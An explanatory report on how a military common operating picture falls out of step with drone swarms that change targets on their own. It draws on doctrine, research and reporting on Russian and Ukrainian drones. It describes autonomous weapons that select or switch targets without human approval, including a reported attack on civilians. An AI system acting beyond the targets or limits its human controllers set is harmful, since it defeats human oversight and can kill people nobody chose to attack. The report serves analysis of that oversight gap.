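# What commanders can know when drone swarms change targets on their own: the common operating picture and how it falls out of step

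## What the common operating picture is and how commanders use it

A common operating picture (COP) is a display of forces and events that several military headquarters build and manage together from shared data. It shows where forces are and what they are doing, usually as symbols on a digital map, and commanders use it to plan and follow operations. American doctrine calls it the "common operational picture". The display always lags the battlefield a little because events must be detected and reported before it can be updated. This lag can matter more with drone swarms, groups of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another as well as with an operator. A swarm that picks a new target by itself may act on that choice before anyone at headquarters knows about it.

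Suppose a task force headquarters has sent twelve armed drones to attack a column of enemy vehicles on a northern road. The wall display shows the drones, the column and a line joining the two. Four minutes ago the drones detected a second column six kilometres to the south, ranked it as the better target and turned towards it. Every symbol on the display was correct when it arrived, but jamming has delayed the drones' report of the change, so the line still points north. An operations officer checks the southern road on the display, sees no strike planned there, and lets a friendly patrol start down it.

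Ground truth is the military term for what is actually happening on the battlefield, whatever any display shows. Here the ground truth is a swarm closing on the southern road. Neither the officer nor anyone else in the building can see this directly, so they work from a picture. How far they can rely on it depends on how it was put together.

### From sensor to headquarters

*Common Tactical Picture Reporting Requirements* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2012), instruction CJCSI 3115.01, names an officer or command at each step of the American chain. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) still included it in a list of directives in March 2017, with a change dated October 2014. Its status in late 2026 is uncertain, so it is safer to treat it as a description of how the chain works than as a rule still in force.

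The process starts when a sensor, such as a radar, a drone's camera or a soldier with binoculars, detects something. The detection becomes a track, which is the record on a display of one reported thing, such as an aircraft, a ship, a missile or the location of a radio emitter. A column of trucks would more likely be entered as a "unit", the instruction's word for a group of people, weapons or vehicles that matters as a group. Either kind of entry can outlast the thing it represents. If the trucks are destroyed, their symbol stays on the map until somebody updates or deletes it. Some entries arrive automatically, and staff type in others. Because typing can overwhelm a reporting cell, the task force commander may restrict manual entries to the items that matter most, so some things people have seen never reach the display.

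Tracks and units then go into a tactical picture, the more detailed and more current display that a unit or task force keeps for its own operations. In a joint task force, the component commanders for air, land, sea and special operations each supply a tactical picture. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the work by type of contact. The air component manages tracks for everything in the air and in space except naval aircraft, which the maritime component manages along with ships and submarines. The land component is responsible for conventional ground forces, and the special operations component for its own troops on the ground.

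Drones that an army battalion launches seem to fit this scheme poorly. The air component handles their tracks because they are airborne, but the people who launched them and know their intended targets belong to the land component. The 2012 division of labour makes no provision for drones that change targets in flight.

The components forward their pictures to the joint data network operations officer, who works for the task force commander and has a cell of specialists. This officer merges the components' data into one database, sets the filters that decide what goes to whom, and settles conflicts in the data. Conflicts can be hard to settle. If the air component reports an enemy column at a crossroads and the land component reports one two kilometres further on, the officer must decide whether there are two columns, or one column and an out-of-date report. The merged data form the common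 tactical picture, the current depiction of the battlespace for one joint operations area. The task force commander is ultimately responsible for it.

The COP proper appears only at the next step, when the task force sends its common tactical picture up to the combatant commander, the officer in charge of American forces across a whole region. The commander's theatre COP combines that picture with other tactical pictures and further sources. An older instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008), covers reporting at this level. The same information can then go on to the Joint Staff and the national command centre in Washington. Most of this reporting moves through one family of software, the Global Command and Control System. The Pentagon still relied on the joint version (GCCS-J) when the Joint Chiefs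 of Staff's *Operating Policy* replaced a 2016 edition of the rules for running it.

Data tends to be older by the time it reaches the theatre COP. The 2012 instruction describes a tactical picture as real-time or near-real-time, whereas the theatre COP includes data that may be near-real-time or older. People at each step also select what to pass on. A combatant commander doesn't need to see every truck in the region, and a display that showed them all would be unreadable.

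The Joint Chiefs of Staff list the baseline information as the position and movement of friendly, hostile and neutral forces, together with map overlays and "amplifying information". The list has no separate item for what a weapon is about to attack, so somebody would have to add that as an overlay or an amplifying note. A display could therefore show the true position of all twelve drones in the invented case and still show the wrong target.

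### Why two headquarters can see different things

For years, the official definition of the COP was a "single identical display" of relevant information shared by more than one command. The glossary of the 2012 instruction uses this wording, which comes from the Defense Department's dictionary. But earlier in the same document, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a managed display that users can tailor, organise and arrange. The two passages do not fit together well, because a display that each user has rearranged is no longer identical.

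NATO defines the common operating picture as "an operational picture tailored to the user's requirements", based on common data and information that more than one command shares. Militerm's *COP*, an entry in the Estonian database of defence terms, gives this definition alongside the older one. In keeping with this, the Estonian terminologists prefer *ühine olukorrapilt*, roughly a shared picture of the situation, and tell users to avoid *ühtne olukorrapilt*, a uniform one. Canada's 2018 definition also describes a shared representation that users can tailor.

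The idea is older than these definitions. In *Building Situational Awareness in Joint and Combined Operations* (1999), Vaughn Fox, a major in the US Marine Corps, complained that officers often misunderstood the joint guidance. He held that the common part of the picture is its databases. Users filter them to build the view they need, and can call up the same view when they have a reason to.

A naval headquarters and an army headquarters in the same campaign show how this works. The naval staff filter for ships, submarines and aircraft over the sea, and keep the land mostly blank. The army staff do the reverse, and show individual companies where the navy has at most a single symbol for a division. An officer who walked from one room to the other would see two quite different maps. Neither is wrong, provided that the record of any given ship or company is the same underneath. The 2012 instruction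 includes a sample message that sets such filters by type of track and by area, down to the corners of a polygon on the map. (Its point of contact is a Commander Tom Cruise of Camp Maverick, so nobody should take its values for real settings.)

Security restrictions also cause users to see different pictures. In *Proposing a Common Operational Picture for Joint Operational Practitioners* (*Canadian Army Journal*, April 2024), Andrew Duncan writes that a COP can hold nothing more secret than its host computer system permits. Its planners must balance the size of the audience against the need to protect the information, so allies on a less secret network see less. These gaps are more troubling than those a filter creates, because users cannot switch the restrictions off and may not know what is missing.

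Two headquarters can fairly easily tell a harmless difference between their pictures from a dangerous one by removing the filters and checking whether they hold the same record, with the same time on it, for the object in question. If the navy hides a patrol that the army shows, the pictures differ but the data agree. If one headquarters has the swarm attacking the northern column and the other has it attacking the southern one, at least one of them holds a false or outdated record, and tailoring can't explain the difference. Tailoring does make the second case harder to spot, because staffs who expect their screens to differ have less reason to be alarmed when they do.

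### The decisions that rest on it

Duncan, a lieutenant-colonel and intelligence officer, proposes building a COP by starting from the decisions it must support. The staff break the commander's problem into no more than ten questions about their own forces, then break those into smaller requirements, and finally into single facts or assessments that someone can report. For each one, they write down who will supply it, how often, in what form and which decision it supports. They should reconsider any question they cannot connect to a decision or to a condition the plan depends on. The method came partly from Canada's military support for distributing Covid vaccines, where officers had no past practice to guide their questions.

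In ordinary combat, commanders use the common operating picture for familiar decisions, such as where to send forces. A commander with a single reserve company checks it to see which part of the front is in trouble and which enemy group is already under attack. If the swarm has switched targets but the display still shows it attacking the northern column, the commander sends the reserve elsewhere, and the northern column advances without being attacked.

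Staff depend on the picture even more directly to keep friendly units apart. Aircraft, artillery shells, drones and patrols may all have to use the same few square kilometres within the same hour, so staff compare their positions with planned routes and with overlays such as the air tasking order, the daily schedule of flights. The officer who released the patrol in the invented case did this correctly, given the information on the screen.

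Commanders also use the picture to approve fires, meaning attacks by artillery, missiles and aircraft. Fox wanted fire support to set the standard of accuracy for the whole tactical picture. A planner moving fuel trucks can tolerate an error of a kilometre, but an officer clearing a rocket strike near friendly infantry cannot. The same picture may be accurate enough for one decision and lethally inaccurate for another made a minute later, even though the map looks no different.

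After an attack, headquarters has to judge what the attack achieved. Duncan's collection plan marks which facts can serve as measures of performance or effectiveness, so staff know in advance what will count as success. If the display wrongly shows the target on the northern road, analysts search there for wreckage, find none and conclude that the weapons failed. The southern column, which the drones actually attacked, stays on the list for a second strike that it may not need.

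Last, commanders use the picture to report to their superiors, often by sending the picture itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the common tactical picture to give senior leaders what they need to set strategic direction. By the time an error reaches those leaders, it has passed through two or three headquarters, and each has seemed to vouch for it by forwarding it.

Some people in a headquarters rely on the live display more than others. The S.C. Collective (2017), a pseudonymous contributor to the website of the Williams Foundation, an Australian air-power think tank, observed that the people who choose targets and plan the next air missions have little interest in what is flying at the moment. In an air operations centre, the display's main users are in the division that runs current operations. The display still matters because the people who watch it have to act within minutes.

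### The display and the person reading it

The software behind the COP can hold a record of the situation, but only people can be aware of it. Writers on the COP often blur this distinction, as if buying the display also provided "situational awareness". Official language adds to the confusion, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff call GCCS-J the Defense Department's system of record for situational awareness.

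The standard account of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who set it out in 1995 and later served as chief scientist of the US Air Force. She distinguishes three levels: perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, understanding what they mean for the task, and anticipating what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before it, so a mistake about what is there tends to lead to mistakes about what it means and what will happen next.

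For the officer with the patrol, level one would be noticing that the drones have turned south. Level two would be understanding that the patrol is now in the path of an attack, and level three would be expecting the drones to reach the patrol in about three minutes. The officer fails at level one because the screen doesn't show the turn, then reasons soundly from the wrong information to the wrong conclusion. A second officer, at the end of a twelve-hour shift, might have a flawless display showing the drones and their new target but never connect them with the patrol. That is a failure at level two, and better data would not fix it. A third officer, with the same faulty display as the first, might know that this type of swarm can change targets, notice that it has been silent for four minutes, and hold the patrol back. So an accurate display helps a great deal, but it is neither enough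 for good awareness nor always necessary for it.

Duncan makes the same distinction more plainly. A COP on its own is "merely an artifact", and it is useful only when people combine it with their own understanding. The Canadian definition of situational awareness that he cites is narrower than Endsley's. It covers the knowledge of the environment needed for a well-informed decision but does not explicitly mention looking ahead. Looking ahead is a large part of the problem with a swarm, because the swarm may move again before the next report.

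### Whether a tidy picture earns its trust

The main criticism of the COP is that it looks more reliable than it is. The symbol for a position that radar fixed three seconds ago can look the same as the symbol for one that a sergeant typed in from a radio call 15 minutes ago, unless the software marks the difference and the reader notices the mark. In several friendly-fire accidents, people have acted on a wrong symbol, with fatal results.

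The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the common tactical picture as an "accurate and complete display" of the relevant data. Read literally, this definition excludes any picture that contains a mistake. Elsewhere in the same instruction, they acknowledge that slow networks and slow processing reduce the value of information. They want data managers, who do not decide whether to fire, to understand how quickly information goes out of date.

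Fox identified one reason why staleness is hard to judge by eye: staffs tend to specify freshness in minutes, but distance matters to the user. If aircraft tracks need an update every three minutes, as in the instruction's sample message, a small drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres between updates, and a jet at 900 covers forty-five. Both tracks comply with the rule, but the jet may be nine times as far from its symbol as the drone. Fox proposed stating the acceptable error as a distance and deriving the reporting rate from it.

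The S.C. Collective made a different criticism of the display, arguing that turning coordinates into icons does not make them information and that a modern COP is not much of an advance on the plotting tables of the Second World War. In its account, the COP shows platforms, meaning ships, aircraft and vehicles, but has no good way to show communication links, jamming or the platforms' effects. It also discards data at the source to keep the map legible, and will have to discard more as sensors improve. This last complaint seems the most important because it bears on trust. The picture is tidy partly because someone has removed things from it, and the viewer cannot see the gaps. The essay describes itself as devil's advocacy and offers no data. It also concedes that the existing Australian system can filter and do some analysis, and puts part of the blame on users who treat it as wall decoration.

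Defenders of the COP can accept all of this and still argue that the alternative is worse. Without shared data, each headquarters keeps its own map from its own reports, with the same late messages and typing errors, and nobody can see where the maps disagree. If the two reports were not in the same database, the data network officer could not ask whether they describe two columns or one. Duncan adds that a shared representation lets headquarters at different levels, and neighbours at the same level, coordinate their actions. Neither he nor Fox measures the benefit, but their argument from how staffs work strongly supports the narrow claim that shared records are better than separate ones.

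The two sides are closer than they sound. The S.C. Collective wants to replace the COP with information fitted to each user's task, open standards for exchanging data, and data merging that can continue locally when the network is poor. This would keep the shared data but drop the identical display, which NATO's definition has already dropped. Practice lags behind that definition. According to a March 2025 headline on Air & Space Forces Magazine's *common operating picture* page, American intelligence agencies thought they could "finally" build a common picture for warfighters.

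Shared data spread a mistake to every headquarters as widely as a correction, which matters a good deal for swarms. If the headquarters had kept separate maps, a second staff working from its own sources might have had the drones heading south and called to report the discrepancy. When every staff draws on the same outdated record, their agreement is no evidence that the record is right.

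## What it means for a swarm to change its own targets

Autonomous retargeting is when machines change a weapon's target after launch without a new human decision. The twelve drones in the invented case did this when they switched from the northern column to the southern one. News reports and company brochures also use "autonomous" for other behaviours, including drones that only steer themselves to a target a person picked. A headquarters needs to distinguish these behaviours because its staff will be missing different information in each case.

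### What the machines change, and what headquarters no longer knows

Suppose in every case that a person gave the drones their orders and that jamming then cut the link.

In homing, a drone follows a target that a person has already chosen. Many Ukrainian drones can do this, according to *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's summary of Business Insider reporting. An operator marks a vehicle on the video image, and the drone keeps tracking it even if jamming or its own steep dive breaks the link. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes a group version that Auterion, an American maker of drone software, showed on a Maryland farm. The operator picked five spots on the image of an old British tank and pressed a button, and five quadcopters flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each to its own spot. Headquarters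 would not know whether such an attack succeeded or, if the target was moving, exactly where it took place, but it would still know what the drones were attacking.

Drones can also change their route. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system that already carries cargo at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, software works out routes that keep the drones from colliding, and the operator takes manual control only for the final minutes. If armed drones rerouted themselves like this, headquarters would lose track of where they were, which is a serious problem for anyone clearing airspace for a helicopter, but the planned target would still be correct.

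Reallocation changes which drone attacks which target, but not the set of targets, which a person chose. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, gives an example from Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive. He says that drones running the company's Nemyx software attack targets in order of priority, and that if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. Taken literally, this means that the drone that switches has changed targets but the group has not. Headquarters would not know which drone was attacking which target or, after losses, which target had been dropped. For example, if twelve drones set out against twelve vehicles and one drone crashes, the software determines which vehicle survives.

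A person might instead approve five vehicles and let three drones pick among them. If a drone switches from one of these vehicles to another in flight, it has retargeted, but only to something a person has looked at and accepted. Headquarters would not know which three vehicles the drones would hit, so a commander who needed a particular one destroyed could not rely on the drones to hit it. Staff could still treat all five as under attack and keep patrols away from them.

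The last possibility is that the swarm attacks something no person has seen, as happened on the southern road. Headquarters would not know the target existed. The display might have no track for it, so staff could not correct the picture by moving a line from one symbol to another. They also could not easily keep people out of the way, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour with twenty minutes of power left can reach anywhere in a circle of about 3,500 square kilometres. Operators can shrink that area by drawing a boundary before launch, as they did for the Swedish drone described in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

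### Cases that are harder to place

The Economist's article says that when one V2U, a Russian attack drone whose wings come in different colours, misses its target, another can take over. A red drone might have the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows the red one missing, the orange drone attacks the first target instead. This is reallocation if a person chose both targets, but if the drones found the targets themselves, the orange drone is taking over a choice that no person made. An observer watching the takeover could not tell which had happened without knowing who picked the target.

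Even the milder version can mislead a headquarters. Here, the drone behind uses its camera to detect whether the first drone missed. If smoke hides a successful hit, two drones attack the same truck and the orange drone's assigned truck drives on. Staff who heard about the first explosion would probably assume that the second attack went ahead as planned. The Straits Times also describes a fault in which a drone that loses sight of the one in front may move ahead of its turn and take the drones following it along.

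If the northern column drives round to the southern road and the drones follow it, they clearly have not changed targets. But the display shows the right target in the wrong place, and the friendly patrol is in as much danger as if the drones had switched to a new target.

A homing failure can also look like retargeting. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone. The Molniya's basic guidance follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without recognising what the object is. When two similar trucks cross, such a tracker could plausibly switch from one to the other. It seems better to call that a homing error than a choice, although headquarters would be wrong about the target either way.

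On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The attack falls between homing and target selection. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the station, and on the approach its onboard computer picked a final target, such as a propane tank, from the kinds of object it could recognise. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert from Kharkiv quoted in Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, called the weapon a preprogrammed tool that had learned to follow certain objects. On that account, a Russian headquarters would have known the site but not the exact point of impact. It would have been retargeting if the drone had flown past the station to attack a fuel lorry two streets away.

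Some drones have no assigned target at launch. *Украински AI*, an article on the Bulgarian site Actualno, retells a New Scientist report that a Ukrainian manufacturer tested ten quadcopters about two years earlier by sending them towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they met. The drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, casts some doubt on the case in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), because other reports suggest that the drones were preprogrammed. If the story is right, the drones selected targets but did not change them, because they started with none. An accurate display would have shown no target for them, which is less dangerous than showing the wrong target because staff can see that they don't know what the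 drones will attack.

### How a group divides targets without a central controller

When a swarm changes targets, the decision may not come from any single drone. *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) compares two imaginary forces of 500 drones. In the Blue force, one operator runs scripted formations, and each drone attacks whichever enemy is near. The Red drones compare what they have detected and assign one attacker to each target. They maintain a consistent shared picture over short-range links, even when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Emma Bates runs a company that licenses software for this purpose, so she has a financial interest in the argument that armies need it. The general mechanism is well established in data centres, where many computers have to agree on one record even when some of them fail.

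In outline, each member of the swarm uses its own sensors to estimate what is around it and how well placed it is to act. It sends its estimate to its neighbours and claims a task. If two claims conflict, every member applies the same rule to decide which claimant gives way. They repeat this until no claims conflict. No member has to see the whole battlefield or give orders to the rest.

Suppose three drones, A, B and C, are each flying towards a different truck that a person selected. A's camera detects a rocket launcher in a wood, and A sends this information to the other two. A could reach the launcher in 90 seconds, B in 40 and C in 70. The drones exchange these figures, and B takes the new target because it can get there soonest. B turns towards the wood, leaving its truck with no attacker. The exchange might take two seconds.

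During those two seconds there is no decision to report, because A's data alone could not show that B would go. Afterwards the decision is stored only on the three drones' computers. Headquarters might receive it a second later over a good link, but under heavy jamming B may reach the launcher before headquarters hears of the decision. Staff could not have worked out the answer in advance even if they knew the rule perfectly, because the drones' own sensors detected the launcher and provided the data for the three flight times.

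A report from one drone also may not reflect what the group has decided. If C missed the last message, its computer might still list the launcher as its own target. C could send that to headquarters even if its radio and camera were working properly, and the display would then show the wrong drone attacking the launcher.

Some groups may coordinate without exchanging messages. CSIS suggests that V2U drones recognise one another by the markings on their wings, but describes this as an unconfirmed inference. If it is right, each drone reacts to what it sees its neighbours do, and a headquarters would have no radio traffic among the drones to listen to.

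### What armed forces have fielded, tested and claimed

Counts of existing swarms vary with the definition. In Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), the Ukrainian writer Artem Veselov complains that people routinely use the word for large raids by Shahed drones. Bates and Quick, who excluded groups that follow a leader and groups that one person controls, interviewed at least a hundred specialists and reported in August 2025 that they had found no evidence of a true swarm anywhere. In *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Robert Tollast says he thinks most current systems are better described as one operator running many platforms. Armed forces have shown swarms of a sort in live-fire trials, he writes, but nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

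If some coordination between weapons is enough to make them a swarm, the oldest example is Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than twenty years ago. Crews can fire it in salvoes, with the first missile attacking the highest-priority target, the second the next, and so on, so that the whole salvo doesn't hit one tank. The missiles share out targets after launch, but they do much less than a group that abandons its task for a better one.

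The V2U is the most important case in combat. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (June 2025) cites an estimate by Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who writes as Serhii Flash, that the drone was flying 30 to 50 sorties a day across three parts of the front. Ukrainian military intelligence said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, though an operator could also fly it manually over a mobile-phone connection. According to CSIS, the drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication. Such a drone cannot report a change of target to its own side, however well the network is working.

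CSIS also describes what may be the closest thing on the public record to a swarm changing its own targets. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left a planned mission after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. Calibre Defence apparently describes the same incident, over the village of Velykyi Burluk on 24 May. Its account, written within weeks of the attack, also describes the drones circling and diving towards cars and people in a market place, but does not mention a planned mission.

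That missing detail matters because witnesses can see drones circle, but nobody can know that the drones abandoned a target without knowing what the target was. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 also still carried modems, so a Russian operator could have redirected the group in May. The incident makes swarm retargeting quite plausible but falls well short of proving it.

In Ukraine's best-known systems, an operator still finds the targets. Pasika, made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering, lets drones find their own way to an area and orbit there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator tells them to strike targets the operator has identified. Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, has worked with groups such as one scout and two bombers. The operator uses the scout to find a target, and the bombers then attack it automatically. The Economist reports tests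 with up to 25 drones.

*Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, in The Standard, reports that Alex Fink, Swarmer's chief executive in the United States, told the news agency AFP that the technology was not ready for decisions about "what's a valid target". Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe software that works out which drone is best placed to continue while the operator confirms the target, so reallocation remains under human control. They say the company's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but a mission need not involve a swarm.

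Rostec, the Russian state arms corporation, makes bolder claims. *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Rostec's statement that one operator can control up to ten Supercam drones. According to Rostec, the first drone to detect a target sends the data to the rest, and they strike together. Rostec also says an onboard neural network can set the order of attack and choose which drone will assess the damage. It does not make clear whether a person has to approve the newly detected target, which determines whether this is retargeting or reallocation.

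There is good reason to wait for evidence. Since 2021, another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has advertised swarms that reassign tasks in flight. CSIS found no public proof that the company had fielded one, and Ukrainian soldiers CSIS interviewed had not encountered any.

The British Army's trial is smaller and better documented. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) announced in 2026 that soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with eight uncrewed aircraft under collective control. The work supports tasks such as reconnaissance, and Dstl does not claim that the aircraft chose anything to attack. More trials will follow in 2026 and 2027.

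American tests have kept a similar limit on autonomy. At Fort Knox in October 2026, four ground vehicles moved and searched as a team, but a human had to approve every engagement (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*). A US Army live-fire demonstration in Germany included coordinated drone strikes (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*). The Army is also combining target-recognition software with software for drone teams ahead of a flight test in Arizona (ExecutiveGov, *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*). A swarm would need both kinds of software to find new targets and divide them among its drones, but the combination could equally be used to give a human better suggestions to approve.

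### Whether anyone has fielded full autonomy

In CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make claims that are hard to reconcile. They write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", where the edge means the vehicles themselves rather than headquarters or its orchestration software. In the next sentence, however, they call the V2U fully autonomous, and they later write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

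The two sentences can be reconciled if "end-to-end" means more than "fully autonomous". Bondar and Mande describe the future standard as a machine that receives a goal and then plans its route, navigates, finds the target and chooses how to strike. A drone that follows a route planned for it and then picks its own target would fall short of that standard. Bondar and Mande do not spell out this distinction, and a reader could reasonably take either sentence as their conclusion. Picking its own target is enough for a drone to make the display at headquarters wrong.

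Newer evidence mostly supports the narrower reading. Meduza reports that the drone that killed the three people in Zaporizhzhia flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators who examined Molniya drones in the city found small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck the station was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view its terrain images and examine code indicating what it would recognise and attack. This is much firmer evidence than footage of drones circling. According to Digi24, Bondar told the New York Times that the Nvidia module was the best proof yet that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

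Still, a human chose the petrol station, and nothing in these accounts shows that the six drones divided targets among themselves. They may have been six separate weapons on similar routes.

Such drones may have become routine by October 2026. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of Molniya-type drones with autonomous functions near Zaporizhzhia every day, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. He also described a drone from Crimea that found a specific target in a Ukrainian port by itself. This is one official's account, and he did not say how many of the drones selected a target.

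Ukraine has gone further than its public rules suggest, at least in tests. According to Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel stores and military vehicles in occupied Crimea. Salon reports that he also said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. So by late 2026 both sides had probably used individual drones that chose targets after launch. The only public evidence that a group had jointly switched from a target assigned by a person to another still involved seven drones over one village.

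## Desynchronisation: how the picture and the swarm come apart

Desynchronisation means that the common operating picture no longer matches what a swarm is doing or has sensed. In the invented case, it began when the twelve drones turned south and jamming delayed their report. But the picture can go wrong even when the radio link is good, and a swarm's data can match the headquarters' picture completely while both are wrong.

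### Three gaps

The display can differ from the real situation, as it did in the invented case. Staff can discover the difference only from someone who sees the southern road independently, such as the patrol.

The display can also differ from the data that the drones share among themselves. Their computers list the southern column as the target, while the server at headquarters lists the northern one. Staff could find this mismatch by comparing the two records, without seeing the battlefield, but they need a working link to the drones.

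The display can also differ from the commander's understanding. The line on the screen may have moved to the southern column while the commander, who approved the northern strike ten minutes ago, still believes the drones are heading for the northern target. Someone would have to ask the commander what the drones are attacking to discover this, because comparing databases would not reveal it.

Closing one of these gaps does not close the others. Suppose a drone's camera software misclassifies a farm trailer loaded with pipes as a rocket launcher. The link works perfectly, a launcher symbol appears at headquarters within a second, and the commander reads it correctly. The drones then destroy the trailer. Nothing was out of step in the sense defined above, because the swarm, the display and the commander all had the same wrong identification. A faster link would only have sent the error to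 headquarters sooner.

The drones' shared data may not even match what the drones do. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first collaborative weapon technologies* (2021) describes a test in December 2020 in which an American F-16 released two bombs fitted with radios and software for choosing targets together. The bombs detected a GPS jammer, ranked it below other targets under rules a planner had loaded beforehand, and jointly picked the two highest-priority targets. Because of a faulty software load, the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and the bombs hit a failsafe location instead. A display that copied the bombs' joint decision exactly would have shown the wrong impact points. The fault was evidently fixable, since the laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* reports a successful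 test with four bombs in February 2021.

The American joint SIAP System Engineering Task Force tried to measure these gaps for air defence. Its *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) scores a picture on eight attributes, including completeness (whether every aircraft has a track), accuracy of position and speed, correct identification, and "commonality", meaning that all participants hold the same track number, position and identity for an object. Where nobody has recorded the ground truth, the paper suggests comparing one participant's data with another's, or checking each picture for consistency over time. These checks can expose disagreements but not a mistake that everyone shares.

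None of the eight attributes covers what an aircraft is about to attack, so a picture could score perfectly on all eight even if every target line were wrong.

### Delay, missing data, sensor error and deception

A late report does not necessarily make a display wrong. If the drones had kept flying at the northern column throughout the jamming, the target line on the screen would have been several minutes old but still correct. A display can also be wrong when the drones' positions arrive every second, because those positions do not correct a target line that nobody updates.

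*Information Latency* (2026) contrasts two measures that engineers use. The age of information is how old the receiver's newest update is. The "age of incorrect information", a refinement from 2020, is how long the receiver's belief has been wrong. If the drones sent their last report five minutes ago and turned south four minutes ago, the first figure is five minutes and the second is four. Headquarters can calculate the first from the report's time stamp. It cannot calculate the second without knowing when the drones turned, and if it knew that, it would already have corrected the display.

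Missing data leave a visible gap in the picture, as with drones that have no assigned target at launch. But if software fills a gap with the last known value, commanders may not notice that current data are missing.

Sensor error enters before the drones share anything, so it tends to produce a shared mistake, as in the farm trailer example. A good decoy has the same effect, but the enemy can repeat it on purpose. If the enemy instead alters messages on their way to headquarters, the display is wrong even though the drones' data are right and the equipment at both ends works properly.

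Phillips, Taylor and Vincent, three US Air Force majors who wrote *Fighting Today's Peer/Near-Peer Fight with Today's Technology* as staff college students, expect China to use that last method. They predict that Chinese forces would stay quiet on American networks and manipulate data until operators lose faith in their systems. They also expect attacks on satellite links, which would push units back to slower radio. The paper does not test these predictions. If they are right, a commander who has been fooled a few times may also disbelieve the display when it is accurate.

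### One decision, from camera to screen

In the earlier example, drone A found a rocket launcher in a wood, and drone B, which could reach it soonest, switched its target from a truck to the launcher. An officer sees this change only after sensing, assignment, transmission, fusion and display, and each step can fail in its own way.

Errors can start with sensing, because A's software has to classify a half-hidden shape from a moving camera. B and C cannot see the shape themselves, so if A mislabels it, they act on the wrong label. Headquarters probably also receives the label without the image, because video takes far more radio capacity than a word and a grid reference.

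The drones then have to agree on which one goes. Suppose A reports that it has found a launcher and could reach it in 90 seconds. C receives the report, then flies behind a ridge and loses contact. C can get there in 70 seconds and never receives B's figure of 40, so it applies the swarm's rule, identifies itself as the best placed, and turns towards the wood. B, which cannot receive C's messages, turns as well. The swarm has split into two groups with different records, each consistent with every message its members have received. Two trucks are left with no attacker, and what headquarters believes depends on which group's reports reach it.

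Civilian drones have this problem too. In *Computing on the Fly*, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop of 47 experts on civilian drones. They warn that when several control stations share many drones, a single lost packet can lead to conflicting commands. They also criticise robotics algorithms for assuming perfect communication, an assumption that fails when an enemy jams the signal.

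Even if all three drones agree on B, their message still has to get from the wood to headquarters. Jamming may block it, or the drones may stay silent because a transmission would give away their position. The screen there would look the same in either case, or if the enemy had shot all three down.

When drones are silent, headquarters might track them with external sensors instead. Hill, Thomas and Larson (2021), in *Autonomous Situational Awareness for Robotic Swarms in High-Risk Environments*, simulated a command system that tracked four drones assigned to five targets without needing them to report back. When the simulation disabled one drone, the system rerouted another to cover its target. But the tracking filter could not directly detect that a drone had been disabled, so it sometimes treated a stray sensor return near the lost drone's position as the drone moving again and produced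 a false track. Each false track lasted one time step, and the next replanning, five seconds later, corrected any bad rerouting it had caused.

That is encouraging for tracking positions, but the simulated command system chose the targets itself, so it always had each drone's intended destination. Anyone watching a swarm that picks its own targets has to guess them from the direction of flight. An observer would see B turn towards the wood but couldn't tell whether its target was the launcher, a truck parked behind the launcher or a bridge further on.

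Next, software at headquarters has to fuse the reports by deciding which ones concern the same object and merging them. If A and B place the launcher 60 metres apart, the software may record two launchers. The SIAP task force calls such duplicates "ambiguous" tracks, and tracks with no real object behind them "spurious". It adds that time lags can make duplicates and mismatches worse if the software doesn't allow for them.

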